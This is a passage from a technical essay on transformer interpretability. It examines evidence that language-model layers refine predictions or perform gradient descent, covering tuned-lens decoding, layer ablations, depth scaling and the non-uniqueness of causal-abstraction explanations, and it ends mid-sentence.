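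On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative in every block of all four networks, most strongly in the higher blocks. In the network examined more closely, the last few blocks corrected the predictions for many images close to the boundary between two classes. Even here the improvement was not perfectly steady, since the final block raised the loss on test images while lowering it on training images.

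### The same test on a language model

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

A cosine of −0.05 means an angle of 93 degrees, so at most 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The first-order argument doesn't apply to the rest. The sign is consistent partly because each measurement treats a passage of 2,048 tokens as one vector with 8.4 million entries, which averages out much of the variation between tokens.

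Belrose and colleagues compare the cosines with those between random vectors of the same length. Only 5% of the random cosines fall below −0.0006, so the observed values are large by comparison. But random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because real updates and gradients are not spread evenly over all directions. An untrained model would have been a better control, as it was in Deutch and colleagues' comparison of prompting with fine-tuning.

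Cosines could also be small in a model that refines its predictions well. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and the model already gives each a probability of one half. The gradient still isn't zero, because it depends on which word actually follows in that text. No layer could predict this part of the gradient, so even ideal updates would have a cosine well short of −1. Without an estimate of the best achievable cosine, it is hard to tell whether 0.05 is large or small.

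### Other mechanisms give the same sign

Training on the final loss makes a negative dot product likely whatever a block computes. Multiplying a block's output weights by a number s also multiplies its update by s. Once training has converged, no small change to s can lower the average loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to s is zero at s = 1. If the loss curves upward along the update, its slope at s = 0 is lower, so it is negative. The slope at s = 0 is the average dot product between the update and the gradient just before the block adds the update, provided the gradient includes the effect of all later layers.

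This argument does not require the block to hold or improve a prediction. An early layer might compute that "bank" refers to a river, and later layers might use that result to predict the next word. Removing the early layer's update would raise the loss, so the update tends to point against the gradient.

Layers that only average independent estimates would also give a negative sign. If ten layers each add a tenth of a target vector plus independent noise, and the loss is the squared distance to the target, the expected dot product between the update and the loss gradient is negative for every layer, although no layer uses what the others have added. The cosine test is therefore good evidence that trained layers are useful, but much weaker evidence about how they work together.

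### Decoding the state at each layer

Another way to study refinement is to decode a prediction from the residual stream at every depth. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W_U to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

In GPT-2, the logit lens's predictions approach the final one fairly steadily, but the method works badly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction is often the input token itself in more than half the layers. Layers can represent the same information in different coordinates, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's coordinates.

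Their tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the lens parameters A and b to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model stays fixed. The decoded predictions have much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens, and they improve from layer to layer. A lens fitted to one layer also works fairly well on nearby layers, so neighbouring layers seem to use similar coordinates.

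The lens could rely on information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the state at one layer of Pythia 410M. Erasures that changed the lens's prediction more also tended to change the model's prediction more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Iterative inference implies that predictions decoded with the tuned lens should improve steadily across layers, but other explanations imply this too. The lens is trained to match the final output, and later states have fewer layers left to change them. A network that built its answer in separate stages would also produce better decoded predictions at later stages, as long as each stage made more of the relevant information easy to extract.

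### Frequent words come first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow the top prediction through the layers of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and grouped the decoded tokens by how common they are. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions with a different token. Gupta and colleagues call this process "Guess-then-Refine".

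This looks like gradient boosting, which starts from the best constant prediction, but the lens could supply that constant by itself. If a state contained no information about the next token, the lens with the lowest training loss would return the model's average output distribution, in which common tokens are the most likely. Early layers might therefore contain no guess, just too little information for the lens to improve on that average.

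Gupta and colleagues tested the lens for bias by retraining it with the contribution of the token "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. The token was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which is evidence against a simple bias towards the tokens that dominate the lens's training. They also found that the lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that always returned the average distribution would pass this check perfectly.

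In another experiment, which did not use the lens, they took the state at one layer while the model was classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. After an early insertion, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a late insertion, it answered "positive" or "negative". The middle layers thus seem to determine the set of possible answers, and later layers seem to select one of them. This is a kind of refinement, but the two phases have different functions, which we would not expect from plain gradient descent on one loss.

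The layer at which a word first reaches the top rank also varies with the word. In Pythia 6.9B, determiners such as "the" do so around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives around layer 20. In three-token factual answers, the first token appears around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because the earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict.

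### Later layers adjust the current prediction

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's update changed. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed many later updates. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the updates after it, even though the later layers mattered about as much for the final output. Skipping a late layer only at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens. So the second half seems to adjust the prediction for the current token without producing much that later tokens use.

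Logit lens results support the same conclusion. From about the middle of the network, the lens's predictions move quickly towards the final distribution. But the logit lens is unreliable on early layers, so part of this change may only reflect the depth at which the output matrix begins to fit the state. The skipping experiments don't have this problem.

Csordás and colleagues then tested whether harder problems use more layers and found no sign that they do. They measured difficulty by the number of facts a question combines and by the level of problems in a mathematics set, with 20 examples at each level. This result is compatible with the finding that nouns take longer to predict than determiners, because the two studies measured different things. If every layer moves the prediction by a similar amount, an answer that starts with a low rank needs more layers to become the top prediction,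 even though the layers do the same work on every input.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and the researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares a seven-step algorithm, which first encodes its input and then decodes it, with transformers trained on synthetic data. Transformers of different depths showed the same pattern, stretched to fit their number of layers. A network can thus stretch a computation over its layers even when the early and late steps do different things, so the computation need not be a series of similar refinements.

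### Updates that depend mostly on one token's state

A gradient step on labelled examples needs information from other tokens, whereas a layer could refine a prediction using only the current token's state. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, measured how much of an update can be predicted from that state. For each state, Yoo took the 64 most similar states at the same layer and fitted a simple map from them to the states at the next layer. The map uses only one token's state at a time. Across seven models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, including two without attention, the predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one.

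Tokens with similar states often have similar contexts, so the map can reproduce part of what attention brings in. Its match with the next state therefore doesn't show that attention contributes little. A match in direction also doesn't guarantee a close fit, and in one comparison, linear maps missed the next state by 41% of its length on average.

What the map misses also affects the output. When Yoo replaced a layer with the fitted map, larger errors went with larger changes in the model's predictions. The average rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91 for the Pythia models and 0.32 for DistilGPT2. We would expect larger errors to do more damage on any account of depth. Yoo also points out that the size of what the map misses depends on the kind of map, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed component of the network.

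### Composition, smooth refinement and averaging

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of why deeper models do better. It isolates the part of the loss that depends on the number of layers, ℓ, and examines how fast that part falls as ℓ grows.

| Account | What a typical layer does | Depth-related loss | Neighbouring updates |
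|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Builds new features from earlier ones | Depends on the data | No general prediction |
| Smooth refinement | Takes a small step along a smooth path | Falls as 1/ℓ³, or 1/ℓ² if errors accumulate | Similar directions |
| Ensemble averaging | Estimates the whole change, with its own error | Falls as 1/ℓ | Nearly unrelated directions |

The average of ℓ estimates with independent errors has an error of order 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so under averaging this part of the loss is of order 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each of the ℓ steps has an error of order 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum is of order 1/ℓ^1.5, and squaring gives a loss of order 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth would therefore halve this part of the loss under averaging and divide it by eight under smooth refinement.

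Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 410M rotate the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the state stops changing early. In deeper models, each middle layer rotates the state by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against composition, although a staged computation spread over more layers could produce much the same pattern.

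Neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles to each other, which counts against a smooth path. To measure how loss depends on depth, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effects of scale. The depth-related loss fell as 1/ℓ raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the exponent of 1 expected from averaging and far from the 3 expected from smooth refinement. But the deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, so separating the two effects relies heavily on the formula, which Liu and colleagues proposed without deriving from first principles.

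They then trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the larger network's layers had unrelated random weights, the exponent was about 1 and the updates resembled those of language models. When its layers were all identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. An exponent of 1 can thus also come from smooth refinement in a network that needs more training. Liu and colleagues consider averaging more likely, but say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same scaling.

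Gradient descent can be such a mechanism. Suppose the initial squared error is the same along every eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and each layer removes a fraction p of the remaining error along an eigenvector, with the values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. After ℓ layers, the fraction of the mean squared error that remains is the average of (1 − p)^(2ℓ), which is 1/(2ℓ + 1). Ten layers leave 4.8% and twenty leave 2.4%, so doubling the depth roughly halves the loss here too.

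The directions of the updates are more informative. In this example, the first two updates have a cosine of 0.79, and by the tenth update the cosine between neighbours exceeds 0.99. In language models, the updates are nearly perpendicular, but the states contain much more than a prediction. If every update had a cosine of 0.05 with one shared direction and were otherwise unrelated to the rest, the cosine between two updates would be only 0.0025. Nearly perpendicular updates therefore rule out simple gradient descent on the whole state, but not in a small part of it.

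### Neighbouring layers respond to each other

The simplest form of averaging assumes that layers make independent errors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a systematic dependence between layers' updates in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Over about 100,000 tokens, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the previous layer's update. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or positively related. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

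This need not change the rate at which loss falls with depth. If the errors of adjacent layers had a correlation of −0.2 and all other pairs were uncorrelated, the variance of the average would be about 40% lower than for independent errors, but it would still fall in proportion to 1/ℓ.

Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether a layer reacts to the one before it. They scaled one layer's update from zero to twice its normal size and measured the next layer's response. The next layer opposed larger updates more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the update, the next layer often added something in the direction of the missing update, especially early in the network. A layer would behave this way if it corrected errors, but not if it made an independent estimate.

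The next layer almost completely cancelled some of the directions in which the previous layer had written most, and strengthened others by about half. Gradient descent on a loss that curves upward in every direction would not strengthen any of them. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

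The sign of the relationship varies between models. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the negative pattern. In the ordinary transformers that *Loop-μP* (2026) examines, the updates of early layers are positively related, and only those of the last layers are negatively related.

### Removing, repeating and swapping layers

Error correction and averaging both spread the computation over many layers, so under either one a network should still work after losing a single layer. They differ in how the remaining layers respond. The table compares two 20-layer networks, each with a target of 1. In the first, each layer removes a tenth of the current error, as in boosting with errors recomputed at every round. In the second, each layer adds 0.05 regardless of what the other layers have done, which is averaging without the noise.

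| Change | Error correction | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1 |
| Remove one layer | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Repeat one layer | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Swap two layers | 0.88 | 1 |
| Updates after a removed layer | 11% larger | Unchanged |

As in earlier examples, the error-correcting network partly compensates for a missing early layer, and with 20 layers, no single layer has to change much to do this. The weak dependence between late layers in Llama 3.1 70B is therefore compatible with error correction in small steps. In a real model, the final normalisation also hides some of the damage under averaging, because shrinking every component by a twentieth doesn't change the direction of the state.

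If layers compose, removing a layer that later ones rely on, or moving it after them, should do serious harm. Most layers don't behave this way. Belrose and colleagues removed each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn, and only the loss of the first did much damage. Csordás and colleagues summarise several other studies in which language models coped well with skipped or swapped layers, apart from the first and last. One of these studies removed half the layers with little effect on a broad multiple-choice test. In all of these studies, mathematics was the exception, which suggests that some tasks do need layers to build on each other.

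Repeating a layer could separate the accounts more clearly, since it should bring a small gain under error correction and overshoot under averaging. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) provides some evidence from a recursive language model, which applies its blocks several times. Extra passes through one block raised the loss by 0.04 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Running two different blocks in their trained order accounted for 0.78 nats of the 1.43-nat difference in loss between the shallowest and the full computation. These results fit composition better than either alternative. But the model was undertrained, and another recurrent model, trained with varying numbers of passes, behaved quite differently.

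### Self-repair as a standing response

When researchers remove a component and others make up for part of the loss, they call it self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already counteract the removed one in the intact model, and that removing it only releases this opposition rather than triggering a reaction to damage.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons from its normal strength, through zero, to full reversal, and measured what 81 later components contributed at each strength. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16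 passing it on. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

In the intact Gemma 2 9B, one neuron lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 2.1. When the signal was reversed strongly enough, the same neuron raised them by 3.9. The contribution of an error-correcting layer with fixed weights can also change sign, without the layer having to detect the damage. If the layer adds 0.5 × (1 − f), where f is the sum so far, it contributes −0.2 when f is 1.4 and +0.2 when f is 0.6.

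Independent estimates would not produce these slopes, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. But the experiment doesn't identify a target that the opposing components steer towards, so it doesn't show that they correct errors. The proportion of opposing components may also be unusual, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Some of the strongest opposing components are at the very end of their models, so single neurons can respond strongly to earlier ones even where the updates of whole layers hardly depend on each other, as in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

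## When a gradient-descent description is a claim about mechanism

One can always write a layer's update as a gradient step, but it takes much more to show that the model computes by gradient descent. Getting from the first claim to the second requires at least four premises:

1. The trained weights, as opposed to some possible weights, produce updates of this form.
2. A single loss covers every layer and every prompt, and researchers can state it without first looking at the updates.
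3. The model stores the quantities that the algorithm needs, above all the prediction errors, and its later layers use them.
4. Changing one of these quantities changes the output by the amount the algorithm predicts.

The network that Cheng and colleagues constructed meets the last three conditions, but it was not trained. For trained regression networks, there is good evidence that the updates have roughly the right form, but much less evidence about what the networks store. None of the regression experiments described so far changed a stored error to see how that affected the prediction.

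### Any update is a gradient step on some loss

If a layer adds the vector Δ to the state h, the loss ℓ(h) = −Δ · h has gradient −Δ everywhere, so a gradient step of size 1 adds exactly Δ. This works for every layer of every network, even one with random weights, because the loss is defined using the update itself. The next layer will need a different loss. The losses Dherin and colleagues derived for the implicit weight update have the same weakness.

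Requiring all layers to share one meaningful loss still allows many different updates. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that any sufficiently small update that lowers a given loss is a step of natural gradient descent on that loss. Natural gradient descent multiplies the negative gradient by a positive definite matrix, which is equivalent to measuring distances differently, and the matrix may change at every step. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), but the layer moves the state by (1, 1). Multiplying (1, 0) by [[1, 1], [1, 3]] gives (1, 1), so the layer has taken an exact natural gradient step.

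Shoji and colleagues note that the time steps in their theory may be the layers of a network that learns in context. They also allow the loss to rise temporarily, provided it is lower at the end of some window than at its start. At least for small steps, their result therefore covers almost any network whose later layers predict better than its earlier ones. That includes networks that run Newton's method or average independent estimates.

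The matrix does show how far an update is from ordinary gradient descent. If ψ is the angle between the update and the negative gradient, the largest eigenvalue of even the least distorting matrix is (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times the smallest. This ratio is 1 when the two directions agree and 5.8 when they are 45 degrees apart. In Pythia 6.9B, where Belrose and colleagues measured cosines of at most 0.05, it would be at least about 1,600, so the gradient would determine very little of the update.

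### What makes the description testable

In the kernel construction, the weights fix the kernel before the prompt supplies any labels, which leaves little to adjust. Given the kernel, the step size and the labels of the two-example prompt, the three layers must add 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14 to the prediction. These amounts can be calculated because all layers share one loss.

The kernel also has to stay the same when the labels change. With only one set of labels, researchers can find a kernel to fit any update that lowers the error to first order, for the reason Shoji and colleagues give. Testing the kernel therefore requires keeping the inputs fixed and varying the labels. The first constructed layer changes the two label slots by −0.25 and 0.25 when the labels are 1 and −1, and changes both by −0.75 when the labels are 1 and 1. The labels 1 and 0 are the average of these two pairs, so with a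 fixed kernel the changes must be −0.5 and −0.25. A layer whose similarities depended on the labels would generally fail this test. GD++ can pass it because it uses only the inputs to change the kernel between layers.

A layer that averages the labels of similar examples would pass too, so a further test is whether labels matter only through the prediction errors. An example with label 1 and prediction 0.25 has the same error as one with label 2 and prediction 1.25. If their inputs are also the same, the two examples must have the same effect on all later layers to pass this test.

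### Why a fixed potential needs a symmetric Jacobian

A shared loss also constrains how the coordinates of the state affect one another's updates. Suppose a layer's update is F(h) = −∇E(h), where the potential E is a fixed, smooth function. Changing coordinate j then changes the update to coordinate i at the rate −∂²E/∂h_i∂h_j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so changing i changes the update to j at the same rate. The matrix of these rates, the Jacobian of F, is therefore symmetric.

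The update F(h) = (−h₂, h₁) fails this test because its Jacobian, [[0, −1], [1, 0]], is not symmetric. In the limit of small steps, it moves the state in a circle around the origin, back to where it started. This could not happen if every step decreased the same loss, although each step on its own is a gradient step on a linear loss.

For attention, requiring a symmetric Jacobian restricts the weights. Suppose a state s attends to fixed tokens through softmax, with query-key matrix A and value matrix V. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) shows that the Jacobian has the form VYA, where Y is a symmetric matrix that depends on the tokens and the attention weights. The Jacobian is symmetric if A and V are both multiples of the identity. More generally, if A and V are invertible, it is symmetric for all tokens only if V is a multiple of Aᵀ, which standard transformers don't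 enforce.

A symmetric A is usually not enough to make the Jacobian symmetric. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) splits the Jacobian's asymmetry into two parts. One comes from the query-key matrix. The other usually remains even when this matrix is symmetric, because the product of two symmetric matrices need not be symmetric. For instance, [[2, 0], [0, 1]] times [[0, 1], [1, 0]] is [[0, 2], [1, 0]].

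Some cases in which all tokens move together are known to have a potential. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) proves that, for tokens moving continuously on a sphere, attention without the softmax normaliser follows a gradient flow if A is symmetric and V is a multiple of A. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) lists the usual restrictions as symmetric weights, a single head and continuous time. It relaxes the first two in part, allowing some asymmetric query-key matrices under conditions on the initial tokens, but still recommends a symmetric value matrix.

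Trained language models are not close to this ideal. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) compares the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of query-key matrices across many pretrained models. Models that predict the next token, such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, had less symmetric matrices than models such as BERT, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Saponati and colleagues attribute this difference to the training objective. Next-token prediction uses earlier tokens to predict later ones but not the reverse, whereas filling in missing words uses each pair of tokens in both directions.

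These results count against one fixed potential for the whole residual stream. They are weaker evidence about a small predictor within it, because the test depends on which variables one chooses and how one measures distance. Even the exact kernel construction fails it in ordinary coordinates, since the examples' slots affect the query's slot but the query's slot never affects them. For the two-example prompt, the Jacobian is −δ times

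[[1, 0.5, 0], [0.5, 1, 0], [0.8, 0.3, 0]]

This matrix has real eigenvalues 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the update is a gradient step under a different inner product. No inner product can make the update a gradient step for the rotation, whose eigenvalues are imaginary, or for Sander and Peyré's masked layers with unnormalised scores, whose matrix isn't diagonalisable.

The choice of inner product also explains why papers seem to disagree about softmax. *Sinkformers* (2021) proves that softmax attention is not a gradient flow in the Wasserstein metric, a standard way to measure distances between distributions, even when the kernel is symmetric. *YuriiFormer* (2026) uses a different metric and describes an attention layer as a gradient step on an interaction energy, "modulated by two learnable transformations". This description is meant for designing faster architectures, and it suits that purpose.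 It is a weak claim about trained models, because the two transformations can turn the step away from the gradient. The energy also depends only on how similar the tokens are to one another, so lowering it need not make any prediction more accurate.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence for gradient descent in a trained model from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
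|---|---|---|
| Suitable weights exist | The architecture can run the algorithm | It can run many other algorithms too |
| The weights are a stationary point of the training loss | Training could come to rest there | Training may never get there |
| The outputs match | The model and the algorithm make similar predictions | Other algorithms may make them too |
| Researchers can decode intermediate values | The information is present at the right depth | Later layers may not use it |
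| Changing an intermediate value has the predicted effect | Later layers use the value as the algorithm does | Another algorithm may predict the same effect |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because a demanding test of outputs can give stronger evidence than a careless intervention. For example, Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained layer and the gradient step failed in the same way on inputs from a wider range. Comparing only final answers gives much weaker evidence. Five solvers, for instance, matched the late layers of Yan and colleagues' networks almost equally well.

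Akyürek and colleagues, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), decoded intermediate quantities of regression algorithms from trained networks. But decoding the prediction error, y − f(x), doesn't show that the network computes it. If a linear decoder can recover the label and the current prediction separately, it can also recover their difference. Checking whether the original label disappears would be more informative, because in the exact construction the error has overwritten it after one layer. A real network might keep a second copy of the label, so finding it wouldn't refute gradient descent, but failing to find it while the error remains decodable would be good evidence for the overwriting.

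### Changing a stored error

The two-example prompt shows what an intervention could add. The labels are 1 and −1, δ is 0.5, and after one constructed layer the first label slot contains 0.75. Now add a small number ε to it. Later layers treat the change like a change in the label, so with many layers left the final prediction moves by

sᵀK⁻¹(ε, 0) = (0.8 × 1.333 − 0.3 × 0.667)ε ≈ 0.87ε

With ε = 0.1, the prediction ends at 1.087 instead of 1. The same calculation for the second slot gives −0.13ε.

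If the model has already used the labels and doesn't return to them, its prediction should not shift. Every layer may instead add up the stored labels, weighted by similarity, without ever correcting them. The table compares the shifts in the prediction, divided by ε.

| Layers left | Gradient descent, first slot changed | Gradient descent, second slot changed | Labels already read, either slot | Labels added without correction, first slot |
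|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.84 | −0.11 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Many | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0 | Grows without limit |

With one layer left, gradient descent and uncorrected addition predict the same shift, so researchers have to intervene at several depths. Raising the error in the second example's slot is especially informative. It initially raises the query's prediction, because the query slightly resembles the second example. It also raises the prediction for the first example, which later layers correct downwards. The query resembles the first example much more, so this correction lowers the query's prediction too. With five or more layers left, the net effect is negative, a change of sign that adding up labels with positive weights could not produce.

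Some other algorithms would give a shift of 0.87ε. The Newton construction of Fu and colleagues reads the labels only near the end. If its approximate inverse is accurate, changing the first label at any depth before that step shifts the prediction by about 0.87ε, and changing it afterward has no effect. Under gradient descent, the effect shrinks gradually as fewer layers remain after the change.

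A missing shift is also ambiguous. The softmax network of Yan and colleagues stores the scaled labels separately from the coefficients it updates. If someone changes a coefficient, later iterations return it to the correct value, so the effect disappears when many layers remain. The network is still solving the regression problem iteratively, but it corrects the disturbance, whereas the label-slot construction would preserve it. Intervening just before the end, when too few layers remain to undo the change, can distinguish this case from one in which the network has finished reading the labels.

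The predicted shift also depends on the version of the algorithm. If the layers use softmax without Yan and colleagues' repair, the shift for the first slot tends to 1.18ε, because the limit is different. Researchers should choose the version before they intervene, since otherwise they could pick whichever one fits the result.

In a trained network, researchers would first have to find the direction that stores the error. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which swaps internal states in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole residual state can transfer several properties at once. It looks for interventions that produce the specific alternative computation rather than only making the model worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patched state may be unlike any the model normally produces, and recommends new prompts and control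 interventions on unrelated states. For the stored error, a good control would be a change of the same size in another direction, which should leave the prediction roughly unchanged.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Interventions don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes it small enough to search almost exhaustively. One way to compute XOR is "either, but not both", and another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

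They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and logic gates could be assigned to each circuit's neurons in 536 different ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. To test each match, they replaced part of the network's state with its value on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct changes is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms scored 100%, in 159 different places in total.

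When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so richer tasks may leave fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models. They also count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations. That distinction matters less if the question is only whether the network runs gradient descent.

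*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind such interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some translation between their states makes interventions on one agree with interventions on the other. If the translation can be any invertible function of each layer's state, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves that task. These conditions include that no layer loses information about the input and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

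A powerful translation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The accuracy of linear translations followed the model's ability much more closely during training. The nonlinear translations failed on test sentences containing names absent from the sentences used to fit them.

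By the same theorem, a sufficiently flexible translation could make a network that runs Newton's method look like one that runs gradient descent. The intervention on the label slot avoids this if researchers use the same linear direction for the error on all prompts and test it on prompts they didn't use to find it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable, so the location has to be part of the claim.

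### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is more of a problem for explanation than for implementation. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under loose enough definitions almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept a permissive definition, because a researcher could in principle use even a contrived translation to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

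One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. The natural method compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then the two results. Another circuit compares the first pair but works out the final answer directly from all four objects. A reversible translation turns this circuit into the natural method, although no part of the circuit compares the second pair. To change only the first pair's result in the translated version, one has to replace the functions of two parts of the circuit at once.

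According to Geiger and colleagues, the contrived translation gives no reason to expect the same behaviour on new inputs. If a system really compares pairs, and it can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, it should also be able to do the task with arrows. They expect explanations to generalise when the algorithm's variables correspond to parts the system uses. This is a reasonable answer, and the failure on unseen names supports it. But it makes the quality of an explanation depend on future tests, so researchers may not know which of two explanations is better until their predictions differ.

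*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is more pessimistic. It attributes many fragile results in the field to the lack of a unique explanation, because explanations that fit the same data can diverge on new data, and having more candidates makes it easier to find a spurious one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens when such an explanation is used in a regulatory filing. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to these changes.

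### The case for useful descriptions that are not unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. They mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests the related and more tractable aim of checking whether different methods arrive at equivalent descriptions, without assuming that any of them has found the true one.

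The gradient-descent description has harmless alternatives of this kind, such as Richardson iteration without a penalty. The updates to the examples' slots can also be described exactly in two ways, as steepest descent on the squared error in the kernel's geometry or as ordinary gradient descent on ½ Σ_i Σ_j u_i u_j K(x_i, x_j). Both descriptions give the same value for every slot at every layer, including after any change to the slots, so asking which one the network "really" performs would be pointless.

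A coarser description can also be the right one. Geiger and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent covers many specific algorithms, such as Adam, and that explanations can stop at different levels of detail. All five solvers that Yan and colleagues compared fit the description "the layers move the prediction towards kernel ridge regression". That description is enough to predict how the final answer depends on the labels, provided the model gets close to the kernel ridge regression solution.

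Gradient descent and Newton's method can produce the same prediction but differ in how much it changes when a layer is removed. In the two-example prompt, eight gradient steps and three Newton iterations both predict 0.90, and raising the first label by 0.1 raises both predictions by 0.08. Either description is enough for someone who wants to know how a wrong label affects the answer. The choice matters to someone who plans to remove a layer, because leaving out one gradient step lowers the prediction to 0.87, while leaving out one Newton iteration lowers it to 0.68.

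## How the reading helps and misleads people who study trained models

The gradient-descent reading can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true of a model, because it gives researchers quantities they can calculate from a prompt and then look for in the network. It can also lead them to overlook anything that doesn't correspond to part of a regression problem.

### Looking for a direction that stores the error

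To find a stored prediction error, a researcher can choose a task with a well-understood learning method, run that method on the same prompts as the model, and search the residual stream for a direction that tracks the method's errors. The researcher can then change the model's state along that direction and check the effect on later predictions. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues did most of this with Llama 3 70B in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), using reinforcement learning tasks instead of regression.

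In one task, the model chooses left or right twice and then receives a reward. A standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from each choice and corrects it in proportion to the temporal difference (TD) error:

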